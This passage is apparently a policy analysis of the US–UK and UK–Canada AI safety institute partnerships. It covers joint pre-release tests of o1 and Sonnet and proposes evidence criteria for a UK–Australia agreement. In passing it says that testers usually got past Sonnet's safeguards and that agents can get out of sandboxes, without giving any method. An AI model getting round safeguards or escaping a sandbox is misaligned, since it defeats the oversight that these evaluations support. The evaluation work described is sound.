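Although the tests were called joint, the American and British teams each ran their own and discussed methods and how to interpret the results. Their hacking comparisons disagreed both times. An official who saw only the American results would have thought o1 better at hacking than its predecessors, while the British results alone would have suggested it was worse. The teams used different tasks, and NIST warns that small differences may be due to chance. With 40 tasks, a score of 45 per cent has a standard error of about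 8 percentage points.

The UK figures also seem to have shifted between the two reports. In November no model scored above 36 per cent on the apprentice-level tasks. In December an older model scored 46 per cent, even though the older models were the same four as in November and NIST described the tasks in the same way. Unless the British team had left that model out of the November test, its score rose by at least 10 points in a month. A change in the test set-up could explain this. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so both teams adjusted their prompts and helped the agent recover from errors.

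The US and UK teams could both usually get past Sonnet's safeguards. Only the US team published its biology findings. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the full technical report on Sonnet, records that the model beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software tools. The UK institute stated for both models that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time".

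The institutes wrote that nobody should treat the Sonnet results as a sign that the model was safe to release. NIST's summaries don't mention either developer changing anything because of the tests, and OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentions the institutes' work but not the results. The partnership produced real tests of unreleased models, but there is little public evidence that the tests changed anything.

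### What became of it

The US–UK partnership continued in a different form after the American government changed in January 2025. In September the two countries signed a broad technology deal. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* with the United Kingdom, the institutes were to work towards best practice in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most capable models, and exchange staff. The memorandum did not list joint tests. It committed no money and was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate economic agreement. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

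After o1, the AI Security Institute's list of publications shows no joint test with the Americans for 19 months, until the assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The list names the partner on that assessment only as "CAISI", initials shared by the American and Canadian bodies, but it was almost certainly the American one. The American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The British and Canadian governments were still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations that October, which would be odd if their institutes had just published one.

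In September, the White House asked developers to hold back models from British testers, and the request reportedly came from an office separate from the testing centre. Even if two institutes work well together, another part of either government can still interfere.

### The UK–Canada partnership

Canada is a closer parallel to Australia because its institute was still being planned when the UK and Canada announced their partnership on 20 May 2024. The table compares the main promises in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) with the public record when the two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026.

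| Promise in May 2024 | Public record by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measures to make secondments and exchanges easier | No known secondment; the governments are "exploring" exchanges |
| Shared computing, including part of the UK institute's priority access | No known use by the Canadian institute |
| Joint research | Canadian money and four Canadian projects in the UK-led Alignment Project |
| Research with the US on protecting social systems from AI risks | Britain awarded 20 grants in April 2025; any Canadian role is unclear |
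| Work towards a memorandum of understanding | No mention in the renewal |

The research is the clearest result. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the Canadian institute contributed C$1 million when the Alignment Project began in July 2025. The money went through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) names the four projects and reports that each gets C$165,000 for one year, with computing and expert support.

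One project, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is about failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a tester who sends 100,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools from other fields that study rare events. Another project uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents, a subject close to the Gradient Institute's.

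These grants are useful, and anyone can trace the money. But the researchers work at Canadian universities, so the projects are not evidence that staff of the two institutes worked together. It is also unclear whether the 2024 partnership was necessary, since Australia joined the same fund before it had such a partnership.

The promise on staff has weakened from putting measures in place to exploring exchanges. The Cabinet Office's account of the renewal refers to "strong existing collaboration" but names no joint test, paper or exchange. Its only concrete example is the June 2026 call to act on cyber risk, which came through Five Eyes.

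Canada has also had to secure some access for itself. In February 2026 a woman killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police. After Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, confronted the company, the Canadian institute gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Nothing in the article suggests that the British partnership helped.

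### Why one partnership produced tests

**Capacity.** In 2024 the British and American institutes both had engineers who could test a new model in the short time before its release, while Canada did not yet have an institute. The two institutes did not need equal budgets. The American one has had far less money than the British one, but it borrowed experts from other agencies, including the National Security Agency for hacking and the National Institutes of Health for biology. Australia could likewise borrow experts from the Signals Directorate and CSIRO.

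Access to confidential models may be the biggest obstacle to a joint pre-deployment test with Australia. The British and American institutes each had agreements with leading developers, so neither had to pass a confidential model to the other.

The UK–Canada research needed a joint budget to fund university researchers, whereas the UK–US tests do not seem to have needed one, because each institute could pay its own staff.

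Britain elected a new government between the April 2024 memorandum and the tests that autumn, and the work went ahead. The long gap in joint tests began around the time of the change of government in Washington. That change may have contributed to the gap, but the institutes may also have had other priorities or tested together without publishing.

**Named staff.** Naming the officials who would run the partnership is sensible, because an official with a new problem needs to know whom to call. The two cases offer no evidence on whether it helps, since neither public account from 2024 names these officials.

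Two cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most. The American partnership had both more capacity and better access than the Canadian one, so either could explain the joint tests. The sample is also poor because it omits Britain's partnerships with France and Singapore. At most, the record suggests that jointly testing an unreleased model requires two teams that can each get access and run tests, and that outside research requires a budget. Australia has some testing experience from the Network's exercises, no published right to early access, and a small budget, so it is closer to Canada in 2024 than to the United States.

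The precedents also give a rough timetable. The first UK–US report came 232 days after the memorandum, and the same interval for Britain and Australia would end on 12 January 2027. Canada's first traceable contribution took just over 14 months, and the same interval for Australia would end in early August 2027. A lack of results in December 2026 would therefore not show that the agreement had failed.

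### A checklist for the UK–Australia agreement

| Result | Evidence that would count | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplan | A public document with tasks, dates and responsible teams | None public |
| Joint evaluation or method | A report saying what each institute did, or a method both have used on the same model | None public |
| People exchanged | Numbers, length of stay and host team | None announced |
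| Research output | A paper, dataset or tool with contributors from both countries, begun or clearly changed after May 2026 | CSIRO project under way; British role unclear |
| Timely warning | A dated record that a warning reached someone who could act before harm occurred | No public case |
| Policy change | An official decision that cites a shared finding | None public |

Ministerial meetings, renewed announcements and the Network's guide should not count as evidence that the partnership delivers, even if officials cite them. The meetings and announcements show only goodwill. Both institutes contributed to the guide, but they would probably have done so without the agreement.

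The results also differ in value. Officials can write a workplan in a few weeks and then ignore it, so its main use is to let outsiders check later whether the work happened. One warning that led a hospital to fix a weakness before an attack would be worth more than several joint papers. It would also be much harder to verify, because the hospital might want to keep the weakness secret.

The UK–US tests set a reasonable minimum for a joint evaluation. The institutes said who ran which test, gave the scores and published a long technical report. Britain and Australia could improve on this by both running some of the same tasks. The British and American institutes mostly used different tasks, so they could not tell whether their hacking results differed because of the tasks or the set-up.

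A policy change counts as evidence that the partnership is delivering only if there is a documented link between the change and a finding. Australia's planned regulator would not count on present evidence, because ministers announced it after the Medicare break-in and have not publicly attributed it to British test results. If the Signals Directorate told agencies to replace a type of software and cited a test by the two institutes, that would count.

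### The case that the agreement matters

The UK institute has been testing frontier models since 2023 and knows which tasks are broken, when a score is suspicious and how agents get out of a sandbox. If its staff pass this on, Australia gains years of experience at little expense, and its new institute can avoid wasting time on mistakes the UK has already made. In ITPro's report on the signing, Tim Ayres said the two institutes would "identify risks early", which is more plausible when one of them has already tested many models.

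Britain could gain a second team to test AI models, which would be useful because one team's figures alone would have been misleading in the UK–US tests of o1. It would also gain an ally, and Reuters reported in April 2026 that Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, wanted to work with other middle powers to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate.

So far there is more evidence that these benefits are possible than that they have occurred. The Australian institute has gained British experience by hiring people and British software by downloading it. It could already check British tests on open models, but not on a model that only Britain has. As for the alliance, public accounts of Britain's dispute with Washington in September and October do not describe Australia helping to settle it.

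### The case that it does not

The agreement appears to impose no enforceable duties and provide no money, and Britain has far more to offer than Australia. The lack of legal force matters least, because the UK–US partnership produced its tests without binding promises. The lack of money matters more for outside research than for tests that existing staff can run. The imbalance is a serious problem if the UK institute has to do most of the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute must avoid overstretching its technical staff as it takes on new roles. They were not writing about Australia, but every new partner takes up some staff time.

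The strongest objection is that much of the cooperation would have happened anyway. Australia took part in the Network's tests and joined the Alignment Project before the agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect and that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. Andy Burnham's November offer of the institute's expertise, published by 10 Downing Street, did not exclude countries without an agreement. The institute's announcement in May was about "deepening" a partnership, which implies one already existed.

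A signed agreement could give UK officials a reason to spend time on Australian problems, which a general offer does not require them to do. It may also include rules on confidential material that make lawyers more willing to approve an exchange. Both effects are plausible, but the public record contains no example of either yet.

The agreement should therefore get most credit for private tests, confidential warnings and long secondments, which Australia could not easily obtain elsewhere. Counting every use of Inspect as a success would greatly exaggerate the agreement's effect. Unfortunately, the public is least likely to hear about the private tests and warnings.

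### What silence means

The two institutes may have done little together since May, or they may be sharing findings they cannot publish. The Canadian renewal shows that governments sometimes plan to use secret channels for this kind of work. A developer's contract could also stop the institutes from naming a model, even when nothing about the test is classified.

The longer the institutes go without publishing anything together, the stronger the evidence that they are idle. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that they are busy or idle, and that idle institutes would publish nothing together. If busy institutes had a 30 per cent chance of a joint publication within six months, six months without one would lower the probability that they are busy from 50 to about 41 per cent. If that chance rose to 80 per cent over two years, two years without one would lower the probability from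 50 to about 17 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a reviewer should be much more patient in 2026 than in 2028.

Governments can usually disclose something about confidential work. In 2024 the UK institute withheld its biology findings on Sonnet and o1 but said publicly that it was doing so. Britain and Australia could similarly publish the number of joint tests, staff visits and warnings each year, along with the median time it took to pass on a warning. If those numbers were too sensitive, a parliamentary committee in each country could examine them in private and report whether the work had taken place.
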